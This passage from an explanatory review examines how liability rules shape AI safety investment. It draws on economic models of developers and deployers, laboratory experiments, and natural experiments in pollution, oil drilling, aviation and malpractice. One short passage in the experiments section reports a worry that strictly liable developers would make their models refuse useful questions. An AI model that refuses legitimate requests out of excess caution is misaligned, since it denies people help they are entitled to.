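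A regulator now requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.38, below its current level of 0.50. The developer can then contribute nothing to safety, because it knows that the deployer must reach 0.38 to sell anything and can still make a small profit by doing so. The developer's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.19, but it avoids a cost of 0.0625, so its profit rises slightly. The product's safety falls to 0.38. Any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 has a similar effect in this example. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed split that gives both companies part of the revenue, some weak requirement will backfire.

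Requirements on both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer 1.0, final safety doubles from 0.50 to 1.0, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without these requirements, each company would like the other to invest more but can't trust it to.

Tsoy finds no backfiring, partly because the deployers in that model behave differently from Laufer's. Tsoy's deployers aim for a fixed total amount of safety data, so they collect more if the developer supplies less, and a requirement below that total has no effect. Laufer's deployer adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives, because each further improvement costs more than the last. When the developer cuts back, the product gets worse until the legal minimum forces the deployer to add more.

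The two papers also differ in when the companies set the price. In Tsoy's paper, the developer trains the model first and then bargains over its fee, so a less safe model earns less. In Laufer's, the developer secures its share of the revenue first and keeps it even if it contributes nothing.

Tsoy's order of events seems closer to how developers sell access to a finished model, while Laufer's fits a long-term partnership better. But many deployers probably can't make up for poor training as easily as Tsoy assumes. The danger that Laufer and colleagues describe could also arise under negligence. If courts held only deployers to a standard of care, and set it low, deployers would work to meet it and a developer might leave that work to them.

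### When users cannot see how accurate a model is

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) drops the assumption that customers can observe the developer's investment. In its model, an operator, such as a doctor or an engineer, asks an AI system whether to go ahead with something risky. The system is either reliable and answers correctly, or hallucinating and gives a plausible answer that is right only by chance. The operator can pay to check the answer, which exposes some but not all hallucinations.

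If the operator is liable for harm to others, they check the AI's advice when doing so is worthwhile and take only justified risks. But the developer spends nothing to improve on the accuracy that publicly available research already provides, because customers can't see the improvement and won't pay extra for it. If the developer is liable instead, it invests in accuracy, but the operator may follow the AI's advice too readily because the developer will pay the damages. Concern for their own reputation restrains the operator somewhat.

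Operator liability can therefore be the better rule only when it makes operators check. De Chiara and colleagues plot an example whose numbers could describe an engineer's project. The project earns the engineer $4 million but has a 30% chance of causing $20 million of harm to others and $4 million of damage to the engineer's reputation. Checking costs $200,000 and exposes 80% of hallucinations.

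With these numbers, a liable engineer checks the AI's favourable answers if the system is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. Below that range the system isn't worth using, and above it checking isn't worthwhile. Developer liability becomes the better rule once reliability reaches about 65%, even though checking is still worthwhile at that level. A liable developer would then raise reliability to about 76%, which makes up for the engineer no longer checking.

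The best rule may therefore shift from operator liability to developer liability as the technology improves. It may also differ between tasks. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a minute, which favours keeping the lawyer liable for invented citations. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rare disease has no comparable way to check the answer.

Good checking by operators can also weaken the developer's incentives. If operators catch 80% of hallucinations, a liable developer gains only a fifth as much from making the system more reliable as it would if nobody checked. De Chiara and colleagues show that better checking can lead the developer to make the system less accurate than is efficient.

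They also consider a compromise that makes the operator liable unless they checked the answer, in which case the developer pays. This rule encourages operators to check, sometimes more than is worthwhile, and courts would need evidence that they did. It also fails once a system becomes so reliable that operators stop checking, because the developer then owes nothing and has no reason to improve the system further.

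All of this depends on customers being unable to observe a system's accuracy. If they could, operator liability would give both developers and operators the right incentives, because a more accurate system would sell for more. In practice, customers can partly judge accuracy from published test results and their own experience, but they can't see the training data. Independent tests could therefore make developers more careful even where the law holds only operators liable.

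A developer can also accept liability voluntarily. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over its AI software's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can encourage people to use the product and also commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement. A customer who can't inspect how the software was trained may still reason that a company facing the claims has probably taken some care.

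### Users who trust the system too much

De Chiara's operators can't see how accurate a system is but guess correctly, whereas real users may guess wrong. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a user who relies on an AI prediction, such as whether a patient has cancer, and has to judge separately what would follow from each possible decision. If the user understands how accurate the prediction is, making the user fully liable is best. The user's willingness to pay then reflects the expected harm, so the developer chooses the right level of accuracy.

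Users who overestimate the system's accuracy put too little thought into their decisions. The developer can also exploit users' mistakes, investing too little in accuracy if they underestimate how much further investment would help, and too much if they overestimate it. Making the developer pay part of the damages usually brings accuracy closer to the best level. Under some conditions, it also leads users to think harder. Users' mistakes are therefore a reason to put some liability on developers even where the law could easily make users pay all the damages.

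Too much developer liability can also cause problems. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, studied systems that occasionally need a person to take over, such as partly self-driving cars. As the system improves, its user becomes less attentive and is likely to do more harm when they have to step in, which only some users realise.

The developer invests too little in such a system, and a larger share of liability makes it invest more. But the developer may then raise the price so high that only users who understand their own inattention will buy the system. These users value being freed from liability for their mistakes, while the others ignore that benefit and continue without the system. In extreme cases, the developer abandons the product. The system is assumed to reduce harm overall, so both outcomes leave people less safe.

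### Stricter liability and the launch date

Liability can also affect safety by changing when a product reaches the market. *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser 2020; journal version 2022) models this effect with a single company that develops self-driving cars while customers can still buy conventional ones. The company continuously decides how much to invest in safety and, after launch, what price to charge. Dawid and Muehlheusser fitted the model to data from the American car market.

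If a car company has to pay a larger share of accident costs, its cars eventually become safer. But it launches later and sells fewer cars at first, so it has less reason to invest in safety early on, and the cars it sells in the short and medium term are less safe than they would have been under milder liability. If liability is too strict, the company may never develop the car.

The authors calculate that the early losses outweigh the later gains, and conclude that under strict liability it would be best not to add to the liability costs that carmakers already bear for conventional cars. A negligence rule works better in their model, because it encourages early investment without reducing safety in the long run. Langlais and Li (2025), in *Which Liability Laws for Robots?*, also studied a single manufacturer and found that the best combination of rules depends on market size, but that extensive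 use of strict liability is never best.

These results apply only partly to chatbots. Self-driving cars replace a dangerous product, so delaying them leads to more deaths. Delaying a new language model may do much less harm if the older model can do most of the same tasks, and the developer can use the time for more safety training. Chatbots also already have many millions of users, so stricter liability can no longer prevent their launch, although it could still delay particular features or successors.

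### Catastrophes, weak enforcement and rival developers

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A scaling law can describe frequent errors, which a developer can count and gradually reduce through training, but it provides little information about an accident that has never happened. Passing costs through fees would also work badly for catastrophes, because a judgment-proof deployer would pay the developer far too little extra for a model that made one less likely. Obidzinski and Oytana avoid this problem in their 2025 model by assuming that both sides can pay damages in full.

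These models also assume unrealistically good enforcement. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce safety requirements perfectly, and De Chiara and colleagues assume that whoever is liable compensates victims in full. If only 30% of preventable harms led to payment, and deployers had no other reason to prevent harm, the effective penalty in the travel-agency example would be 30% of its proper level. Where the agencies train the model themselves, this would reduce the safety data used to train each chatbot by about 45%.

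Finally, each of these liability models has only one developer. Tsoy sketches a case with several and finds that investment in safety need not change if deployers find it costly to switch. Rivals then force the developer to lower its fee, but a deployer will still pay as much extra for a safer model as before. If switching were free, developers would cut prices until they earned nothing from their customers. Tsoy also considers open-weight models, which anyone can download. Deployers can still train these models themselves, but without a developer's continuing investment, the total amount of safety training is generally lower.

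None of these models includes a race to release first. Dawid and Muehlheusser's carmaker can delay its self-driving car without losing customers to a competitor, but an AI developer that spends another month on safety training may lose customers to a rival. Liability that applies equally to every developer may reduce the pressure to release early by giving all of them a reason to wait. If it applies mainly to the richest developers, because only they can pay damages, they could lose business to companies that have less to fear from a lawsuit.

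## Laboratory experiments on liability rules

The models so far assume that anyone who might be held liable works out how much a precaution is worth to them and takes it if it costs less than that. Economists have tested this assumption by giving volunteers real money, a risk of harming someone else and a way to reduce that risk. If two groups of volunteers differ only in the liability rule they face, a difference in their behaviour probably comes from the rule. The results are much harder to apply to companies, because the volunteers are usually students playing for a few euros.

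### Paying to prevent an accident

Angelova and colleagues ran their experiment with 192 undergraduates in Jena, Germany. The students first spent five minutes adding two-digit numbers. In each session of 32, the two who solved the fewest sums went home, and the other 30 each earned 40 units of experimental money, worth about €6.70. Having the students earn the money was meant to make them treat it as their own.

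Each student then made up to ten decisions, in two phases of five, with a new 40 units for each phase. Each decision carried a 5% chance of an accident that would destroy all of another student's money, which was 30 units in some sessions and 50 in others. The student could pay 1 unit to cut the chance to 1%. The instructions called the accident an "event" and never mentioned injurers or victims.

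Without liability, the accident cost the decision-maker nothing. Under strict liability, the decision-maker had to compensate the victim, up to the limit of their own funds. Under negligence, they owed this compensation only if they had not paid for the precaution in that round. A purely selfish student would therefore always pay for the precaution under either liability rule, but never without liability.

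| Rule | Predicted share of occasions on which students pay | Actual share, harm of 30 | Actual share, harm of 50 | Actual share, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Strict liability | 1 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Negligence | 1 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Liability made students more careful, but it raised the share by only 16 to 20 percentage points instead of the predicted 100.

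About 60% of this shortfall comes from students who paid when they had no financial reason to. Many of them probably cared about the other person. Without liability, each extra point on a seven-point scale of self-described selfishness made a student about 16 percentage points less likely to pay, but under liability, selfishness made no clear difference. Liability therefore seems to have worked mainly by making selfish students behave like considerate ones. The design may also have encouraged generosity, because students decided before learning whether they would be the injurer or the victim, whereas an AI company knows it would be the injurer.

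Liability will change developers' behaviour less than the accident model predicts if they would test their models thoroughly anyway, whether because their staff care about the public or because a scandal would drive away customers. It should have the most effect on developers with the weakest motives of this kind.

The rest of the shortfall comes from students who faced liability and still didn't pay. Some of this was carelessness. Angelova and colleagues estimate that about 15% of decisions went against the student's own preference. Even allowing for these mistakes, only 63% of students preferred to pay under strict liability and 69% under negligence.

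The small stakes may explain much of the rest. With a harm of 30 units, strict liability made the precaution worth 1.2 units to a student who had to pay 1 unit for it, so skipping it cost about 3 euro cents on average. Even in the sessions with the strongest incentive, skipping it cost at most 17 cents. These amounts also counted only if the student was the injurer in the phase the experimenters picked for payment. A company deciding whether to risk a $100 million judgment would presumably calculate more carefully.

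### Why inability to pay made no difference

When the harm was 50 units, no student could compensate the victim in full, but this did not measurably change how often students paid for the precaution under either rule. The theory of the judgment-proof problem predicts this result. With these numbers, a selfish student should pay for the precaution if they have more than 25 units under strict liability or 20 under negligence, and every student still had at least 35.

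Students had more to lose when the harm was 50 units, because an accident could take everything they had left rather than only 30 units. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that a company will buy a cheap precaution even if it could not pay for the whole disaster. It provides no evidence about a start-up with almost nothing to lose, or about a large developer considering a very expensive precaution. To test those cases, the experimenters would have had to give some students perhaps 15 units, or charge much more for the precaution.

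### Choosing how much care to take

The small difference between strict liability and negligence in Jena could easily be due to chance. An earlier experiment, Kornhauser and Schotter's *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (1990), found that the two rules had different effects. As Angelova and colleagues describe it, subjects chose their level of care from a range instead of either paying or not paying. Under negligence, they kept to the legal standard over 35 rounds, as long as it was at the best level or not too far above it. Under strict liability, they spent too much on care in the early rounds and too little in the last ones.

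The experiments also differed in that Kornhauser and Schotter's subjects had not earned the money they were risking, and their accidents hurt nobody else in the room. But the range of choices may well be the main reason for the different results. A negligence standard gives people a level of care to aim for, which they would have to work out themselves under strict liability. This advantage disappears when they have only a yes-or-no choice.

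Safety investment in AI is a matter of degree, so in this respect Kornhauser and Schotter's experiment is closer to a developer's problem. But developers don't yet have a clear standard to meet. No court has decided how many weeks of testing a model needs or how much dangerous text a developer should remove from its training data. Until courts or regulators set such standards, negligence may work less well for developers than it did in the laboratory.

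Negligence also had an unrealistic advantage in the Jena experiment, because the computer always detected whether a student had taken the precaution. Courts can't see much of the work that goes into training a model, which is the main theoretical argument for using strict liability to encourage careful training. An experiment could test this argument by offering two precautions, one visible to the court and one hidden, and checking whether a negligence rule leads people to neglect the hidden one.

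### Liability too weak to deter

Many people harmed by AI will never receive compensation, so it matters whether a poorly enforced liability rule has any effect. *Laws and Norms* (Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, 2019) studied this with 196 participants in Québec and Strasbourg. In each round, participants played in new groups of four, and each chose between two actions. The harmless action earned 6 units. The harmful action earned 14, 16, 20 or 22 units, depending on a random draw that only the participant saw, but it also took 4 units from each of the other three. The harmful action therefore made the group as a whole better off only when it earned 20 or 22 units.

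Some participants faced no liability. Others had to pay the full 12 units of damages, either whenever they chose the harmful action (strict liability) or only when it made the group worse off (negligence). The computer always enforced the rule in some sessions and only half the time in others. Enforcing it half the time reduced the expected damages to 6 units, so a selfish participant would still earn more from the harmful action in every case.

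The table shows how often participants chose the harmful action when it made the group worse off.

| Rule | Harmful action earns 14 units | Harmful action earns 16 units |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 88% | 97% |
| Negligence, enforced half the time | 54% | 75% |
| Strict liability, enforced half the time | 42% | 64% |
| Negligence, always enforced | 15% | 15% |
| Strict liability, always enforced | 10% | 18% |

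Even the half-enforced rules prevented a good deal of harm. Deffains and colleagues attribute this partly to participants caring more about each other under liability. Without liability, participants treated a loss of 1 unit to others like a loss of about 0.28 units to themselves. The figure rose to 0.37 under negligence and 0.50 under strict liability. When the researchers controlled for lasting differences between individuals, the increase remained, but the gap between the two rules was no longer statistically significant.

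Most of the improvement, however, came from the lower expected profit rather than from people's greater concern for others. When the harmful action earns 14 units, the researchers' formula predicts that 89% of participants will choose it without liability. If half-enforced strict liability only reduced the expected profit, the predicted share would fall to about 53%. The greater concern lowers it further to about 38%, close to the 42% who actually chose the action. A weak rule can thus work largely by making harm less profitable, so that the concern people already have is enough to stop them.

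The second phase of the Jena experiment provides some evidence in the other direction. Students without liability paid for the precaution more often when the victim had more to lose, but Angelova and colleagues saw no such pattern under liability. They suggest that liability may crowd out this sensitivity to the victim's loss. But the finding rests on a single comparison between two groups of 30. Deffains and colleagues provide stronger evidence from 3,920 decisions in an experiment designed to study the question, though their evidence depends on their model of how people weigh their own gains against other people's losses.

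It is less clear why liability increased concern for others. A rule may signal that an action is wrong, or it may expose people to blame. After each round, participants could express disapproval of the others, and later they could pay to fine them. They mostly disapproved of people who had caused harm, even if those people had paid compensation or the group had gained overall. People criticised after a harmful choice were less likely to repeat it. According to Deffains and colleagues, *Unpacking Negligence Liability* (Eisenberg and Engel, 2016) separated these effects and found that the rule itself, the blame and the damages each discouraged harm.

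Strict liability also deterred some participants from an action that was worth taking. When the harmful action earned 20 units, it was better for both the participant and the group, even after full compensation. Yet about 17% of participants avoided it under strict liability, compared with 6% or fewer under negligence. This gives some support to Ramakrishnan's worry that strictly liable developers would make their models refuse useful questions. However, the students held back even though it cost them money, whereas Ramakrishnan's developers would hold back to save money.

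### Experiments about AI

The experiment in *AI devices and liability* (Boun My, Jacob and Lefebvre, 2024) had three roles: a scientist who provides the AI, a producer who uses it to make a device, and a consumer who decides whether to buy the device. Some devices were semi-autonomous, so the consumer could help control the risk of an accident, while others were fully autonomous.

In an experiment by Boun My and colleagues, making the scientist and the producer liable reduced their misbehaviour. Making consumers liable gave them more reason to control a semi-autonomous device. Consumers were less willing to buy a device when they were liable for it but could not control it. The researchers conclude that producer liability is important for consumers' confidence, especially in fully autonomous products.

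These results fit the theoretical models of developers and users. Each party takes more care when it has to pay, and making the user pay is most useful when the user can reduce the risk. The finding about the scientist comes closest to the case of a company that trains a model for others to use. It supports the predicted direction of the effect, but the size of an effect in such a game depends heavily on the payoffs the experimenters choose.

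A study in progress by Briquet and three co-authors uses theory and an experiment to compare liability rules for doctors who use an AI tool for diagnosis. The rules are strict liability, no liability and loss of chance, which compensates patients for a reduced probability of recovery. Doctors invested less in checking as the tool became more reliable, which the model by De Chiara and colleagues would suggest. Loss of chance always gave them the strongest incentive to check. Compared with that rule, strict liability made them less likely to prescribe a risky but promising treatment when it was the right choice. This is another sign that strict liability can discourage useful risks as well as harmful ones, although here the liability falls on the AI's user rather than its developer.

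### From students to companies

Companies could respond to liability more strongly than students do. A large developer has lawyers and finance staff to estimate what a claim would cost, and its managers may feel less free than a student to spend money on strangers' safety when the law doesn't require it. Such a company would take less care without liability and more with it, which is closer to the accident model. Angelova and colleagues caution that an individual's attitude to risk does not translate directly to a company, where size and access to finance also matter.

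Other features of companies could weaken their response to liability. A safety decision may involve engineers, managers, lawyers and a board, and perhaps none of them feels personally responsible for the outcome. A manager who saves money by shortening a test may have left by the time a court awards damages. A company's lawyers can estimate the cost of a claim, but they can also find ways to avoid paying it.

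The greater concern for others that Deffains and colleagues found is probably the hardest result to apply to companies. Such concern may influence an engineer deciding how to handle questions about self-harm, but a company can also treat damages as a business cost.

Real AI accidents are also much harder to predict than laboratory ones. The students in Jena knew both accident probabilities exactly and had an on-screen calculator to combine them over several rounds. A student who never took the precaution had a 23% chance of causing an accident in each phase. A developer may face a catastrophe that has never happened, and its own experts may put the probability anywhere from one in a hundred to one in a million. Experiments with known and fairly frequent accidents provide little evidence about how a developer would respond to such a risk. They are more relevant to common harms, such as dangerous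 medical advice.

The students in Jena could also respond to liability only by paying for a precaution that was certain to work. A developer has other options, such as adding a filter, and might use them without changing how it trains its model.

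## What happened to accidents and pollution when liability rules changed

Courts and legislatures sometimes change liability for some companies but not for similar ones. Economists call this a natural experiment because they can compare the two groups almost as if an experimenter had set them up. They usually use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time. Suppose a ruling weakens liability in some states, and pollution per plant then rises from 100 to 110 tonnes in those states and from 100 to 103 tonnes elsewhere. Researchers would attribute 7 tonnes of the increase to the ruling, assuming that pollution would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both groups. They can't observe whether that is true, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends before the ruling.

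The companies in these studies had lawyers, budgets and subsidiaries, and some faced losses of many millions of dollars, but none of them built AI. A fall in accidents does not by itself show that companies took more care, so the studies most useful for AI also recorded how companies and their customers changed their behaviour.

### A ruling that protected parent companies

Superfund, the American law on contaminated land, makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up, even after the sites have closed. Cleaning up a site on the government's priority list costs about $43 million on average. If the polluter was a subsidiary that could not pay, the government could try to collect from its parent company. Congress had not said when a parent counts as an operator, and federal appeals courts disagreed. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or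 merely had the power to, while in others it was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud.

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent company was liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. The ruling reduced parent companies' liability in about half the country and changed little in the other half.

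Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to study 6,953 parent companies and their plants from 1994 to 2003. They compared plants owned by the same parent, so a company that was cutting its environmental budget everywhere would not distort the result. They also controlled for national trends in the use of each chemical.

In the five years after the ruling, the affected plants increased their toxic ground pollution by 5% to 9% relative to the others. Their emissions to air and water did not measurably change, and Superfund cleanups focus on ground pollution. Independent plants, which had no parent company for the ruling to protect, also showed no increase. Both results make it more likely that the ruling caused the increase.

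The plants made fewer improvements to their production processes, such as modifying equipment or controlling chemical reactions better. Plants have to report these improvements to the government. On average, they reported one for about 5% of the chemicals they handled each year, and the ruling lowered that figure by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. Akey and Appel found no change in operating practices, such as record keeping and maintenance schedules. Higher production does not explain the extra pollution, since output and employment hardly changed.

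This study comes closer than any other here to measuring safety investment inside a company. Process improvements change how a plant makes its product, much as safety training changes a developer's model. Both can cost a lot upfront, and outsiders rarely see them. When the threat of liability weakened, companies cut back on process improvements but did not change their record keeping. An AI developer might do the same with safety training, though it may know less about its model's risks than a chemical plant knows about the substances it releases.

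The extra pollution came from subsidiaries with below-average credit scores. This fits the judgment-proof problem, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay. The increase was also larger where the parent was close to financial distress or already faced cleanup costs, and where executives' pay rewarded risk more. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result, because the groups also differed in other ways.

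The main result has weaknesses too. Companies report their own emissions, although the government audits them and can penalise false reports. About 85% of the records show no ground pollution, so the average hides large differences between plants. Akey and Appel measured pounds of chemicals rather than illness or cleanup costs, but pollution rose about as much for chemicals known to harm people as for the rest.

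The ruling left subsidiaries fully liable. It only freed parents that kept out of a plant's daily operations from paying the part of the bill that exceeded the subsidiary's assets. The 5% to 9% is therefore the effect of removing those parents' liability, and abolishing all liability might have had a larger effect. If courts applied the same rule to an AI developer with a poorly funded subsidiary, the developer would also have a reason to stay out of the subsidiary's safety decisions.

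*Accidents Waiting to Happen* studied states' adoption of strict liability for polluters. It found that strict liability made accidental releases rarer and less severe, but this effect appeared only when the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution had influenced the states' choice of law. States with many spills may be more likely to pass strict laws, which could make the laws look useless or even harmful in a simple comparison.

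### Texas drillers who could walk away

An oil company is supposed to seal a well at the end of its life, which typically costs $22,000 to $180,000. A small driller can avoid the cost by going out of business and leaving an "orphan" well. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every driller to post a bond, a guarantee that someone else will pay for environmental damage if the driller doesn't. Firms that sell these guarantees charge more to drillers with few assets or poor safety records. From March 2002, each driller had to comply at its next annual licence renewal. The state had already assigned the renewal months, so drillers could not choose when to comply.

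*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) found that the requirement substantially improved the environmental record of small drillers and reduced their production. Many left the industry. Among the smallest fifth of firms, the share leaving rose from about 17% in the year before the requirement to 28% in its first year. Among the largest fifth, it stayed at 7%.

The number of orphan wells left by drillers going out of business fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%, and blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69%. Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no such change, and still found a 51% fall in blowouts.

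Some of this improvement came from greater care. But the drillers with the worst environmental records also left the market, and production shifted to larger firms that followed the rules, according to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the research. Boomhower's totals do not show how much each change contributed. A similar requirement for AI companies could make the industry safer by driving out careless start-ups, even if no remaining developer trained its models differently.

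The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the evidence on departures. The blowout records are statewide and hard to match to individual drillers. Boomhower also measured the falls in violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the law passed, rather than from the date of each driller's bond. Drillers had good reason to improve before they needed a bond, since a poor record would make it more expensive, but something else that happened in Texas that summer could also have contributed to the falls. Boomhower checked the state's other rule changes for drillers in 2001 and 2002 and found that most were procedural.

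### Passing the danger to someone with less to lose

A large company can also avoid liability by letting a smaller company do the dangerous work. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) examined hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. These hazards can lead to enormous claims, but a small firm with few assets may have closed long before the claims arrive. Ringleb and Wiggins argued that changes in liability rules in the early 1970s gave large companies a reason to hand hazardous tasks to such firms, and linked those changes to a substantial rise in the number of new small companies in risky industries between 1967 and 1980.

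However, they counted new firms and did not track whether particular tasks moved from one company to another. Small firms could have entered these industries for other reasons, such as liability raising prices and making room for newcomers. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* more cautiously suggests that small firms may have specialised in riskier production under strict liability, but that there were not necessarily more of them.

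Oil wells provide more direct evidence, because state records follow each well from owner to owner. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that wells earning little revenue change hands especially often and tend to go to companies with lower revenue. After the transfer, these wells produce about as much as similar wells but are less likely to be sealed. The difference is 5 percentage points, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026), which describes data from four states over three decades. Some buyers may run old wells more cheaply, but a seller trying to avoid the cost of sealing a well would also look for a buyer with few assets to lose.

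A developer could not easily hand over the training of a leading AI model in this way, because training costs far more than a firm without assets could raise. Fine-tuning and deployment are much easier to hand over. A developer worried about claims over medical advice could leave that market to start-ups that build on its model. Its own safety record would then improve, but patients would get advice from companies that could not pay for the harm their mistakes caused.

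### Fewer crashes after makers stopped being liable

Makers of small aircraft could once be sued over any plane they had built, including some from the 1930s. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most product-liability claims over small planes more than 18 years old. About two-thirds of the American fleet was already older than that.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that planes had fewer accidents once their makers were no longer liable for accidents. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) puts the reduction at about 13.6%. An opponent of AI liability might take this as proof that liability makes products more dangerous.

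But the study measures how careful owners and pilots were, not the makers. The makers had built these planes at least 18 years earlier and choose safety features for a whole model, so they could do very little about a particular plane as it turned 18. Its owner could stop flying it at night or retire it.

Many owners retired old planes sooner and made fewer night flights, and pilots became more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Pilots can do most to prevent accidents that don't involve mechanical failure, and these fell notably. Helland and Tabarrok interpret this as a reduction in moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

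An earlier version, by Helland and Tabarrok (2008), estimated a reduction of 11.2%. Planes that turned 18 in the years after the act also had about 11.6% fewer accidents. The reduction disappeared when the researchers pretended that Congress had passed the act in 1987. Comparing only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes suggested a fall of about 15%, but this could have been due to chance. The evidence on seat belts and flight plans is weaker because it comes from accident reports, which leave out pilots who landed safely. Helland and Tabarrok partly solved this problem by separately analyzing accidents caused only by the weather.

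The act also shifted some liability to other people. AVweb's *GARA* explains that pilots, mechanics, owners and makers of parts became more exposed to claims. A passenger who could no longer sue the manufacturer might sue the pilot. Some of the extra care may therefore have come from people who faced more liability and could still reduce the risk.

For AI, these results are mainly evidence about users and deployers. The model by De Chiara and colleagues predicts that people check an AI system's answers more carefully when they bear the cost of mistakes, and the results support this. The act left aircraft makers liable for a new plane's first 18 years, so the results do not show whether makers would design new planes less carefully without liability. AI developers also differ from aircraft makers because they can keep retraining a model that runs on their own servers. They are in a similar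 position only after they release a model's weights publicly, because they can no longer change the copies people download.

Rubin and Shepherd reached a similar conclusion about a much wider range of accidents. They linked the liability reforms that American states passed between 1981 and 2000 to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths outside road traffic. Most of these reforms limited what injured people could claim. Lower liability costs may have made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, or people may have become more careful. But total deaths do not show whether manufacturers took less care, because these other changes could have offset any resulting deaths.

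### Why the malpractice studies disagree

Medicine has produced the most research on whether tort law deters carelessness, but reviewers still disagree. A review in the legal journal Jotwell called the wider evidence "maddeningly inconclusive". Most studies look at caps on damages for pain, distress and other losses that have no market price. If the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors careful, a cap should make them less careful.

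*First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) studied millions of American births. *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?* (Yang, Studdert and Subramanian, 2012) also studied births, and included the price of doctors' liability insurance. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) used hospital records and health surveys. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) focused on injuries that hospitals should be able to prevent.

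| Study | Change in liability | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currie and MacLeod | Damage caps | Complications and caesarean sections | Both increased |
| Currie and MacLeod | Limits on making one defendant pay for the others | Complications and caesarean sections | Both decreased |
| Yang and colleagues | Insurance prices and liability reforms | Poor outcomes at birth | No association |
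| Frakes and Jena | Damage caps | Deaths from selected conditions, avoidable hospital stays, cancer screening, injuries to mothers in childbirth | No clear effect |
| Frakes and Jena | A higher legal standard of care | The same | Care improved |
| Zabinski and Black | Damage caps in five states, 2003–2005 | Preventable injuries in hospital | Injuries increased |

Currie and MacLeod probably found opposite effects for the two reforms because they protect different defendants. Under the "deep pockets" rule, a patient could collect the whole award from a rich defendant, such as a hospital, even if a doctor was mostly to blame. Limiting this rule leaves each defendant responsible for more of its own share, which can give the doctor more reason to be careful. A cap only reduces the amount a defendant has to pay for a mistake.

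The researchers also found more caesarean sections after caps, though the number should have fallen if fear of lawsuits had been driving doctors to operate unnecessarily. According to Healthcare Economist's *Tort reform and birth outcomes* (2008), the reforms had less effect on high-risk births. The researchers assumed that doctors have less choice about treatment in those cases, so the effect should be smaller there if the law works by changing doctors' decisions.

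Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. A patient's risk of dying depends on age, illness and other things doctors can't control, so a small change in carelessness may not show up in the death rate. Preventable injuries are a more sensitive measure. According to Relias Media, a publisher for hospital managers, research by Black found that injuries rose after caps but deaths did not.

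This cannot explain everything, because Frakes and Jena also counted preventable injuries to mothers and found no clear effect of caps. Their estimates were also fairly precise. At one end of the likely range, having no cap reduced hospital deaths from the selected conditions by only 2%. But their hospital records end in 2005, so they cover little of the period after the caps that Zabinski and Black studied. The effect of a cap may also vary by state, depending on its level and on how large awards had been. An earlier version of Zabinski and Black's research covered only Texas, and Frakes and Jena warned against relying on a single state. The later version covers five states, which partly addresses that concern.

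Frakes and Jena offer a more basic explanation of why a cap on awards changes little. American courts have usually judged doctors by what other doctors do, so a doctor who follows common practice has met the standard, whatever the size of the possible award. The threat of a lawsuit makes such a doctor more careful only if courts might misjudge what common practice is.

They tested this idea with a different reform. Many states once judged doctors by local customs and later switched to a national standard. Where local care had been below that standard, the switch raised what the law required, and the quality of care improved substantially. Where the switch lowered the requirement, care did not get worse. The published version, by Frakes and Jena (2016), concludes more cautiously that higher standards may improve care.

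This may be the most important lesson from medicine for AI developers. Courts judge developers partly by industry practice, so if every developer tests its models for two weeks, doubling the damages may not persuade any of them to test for four. A court or legislature that required four weeks could have much more effect, at least on developers that test for less. A state with poor medical care could adopt a higher standard from the rest of the country, but there is no more careful AI industry to copy, so the higher standard for AI would have to come from experts or regulators.

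### Where liability changed behaviour

Changes in liability clearly affected the polluting subsidiaries and the Texas drillers, but the effect on doctors is much less certain. Four differences between these cases probably explain much of the contrast, although the industries differ in many other ways and there are too few to test each difference separately.

Companies are easier to hold responsible for harm that can be measured and traced. An unsealed well has a known location and a recorded owner, and chemicals in the ground can often be traced to a nearby plant. Medical injuries are much harder to trace because sick patients often get worse even with good care. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* notes that few real injuries lead to payment, while many invalid claims succeed. Doctors therefore gain less from being careful. Injuries that are hard to trace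 are also hard to study, so liability may appear to fail in medicine partly because researchers have missed some of its effects. A chatbot's dangerous advice about household chemicals leaves a written record, but a model that makes thousands of business decisions slightly worse may leave nothing that anyone would recognise as an injury.

For liability to encourage care, the defendant also has to be able to pay damages. In the Bestfoods study, financially weak subsidiaries accounted for the extra pollution, and in Texas the bond changed how small drillers behaved but had little effect on large ones. AI start-ups with few assets raise the same problem.

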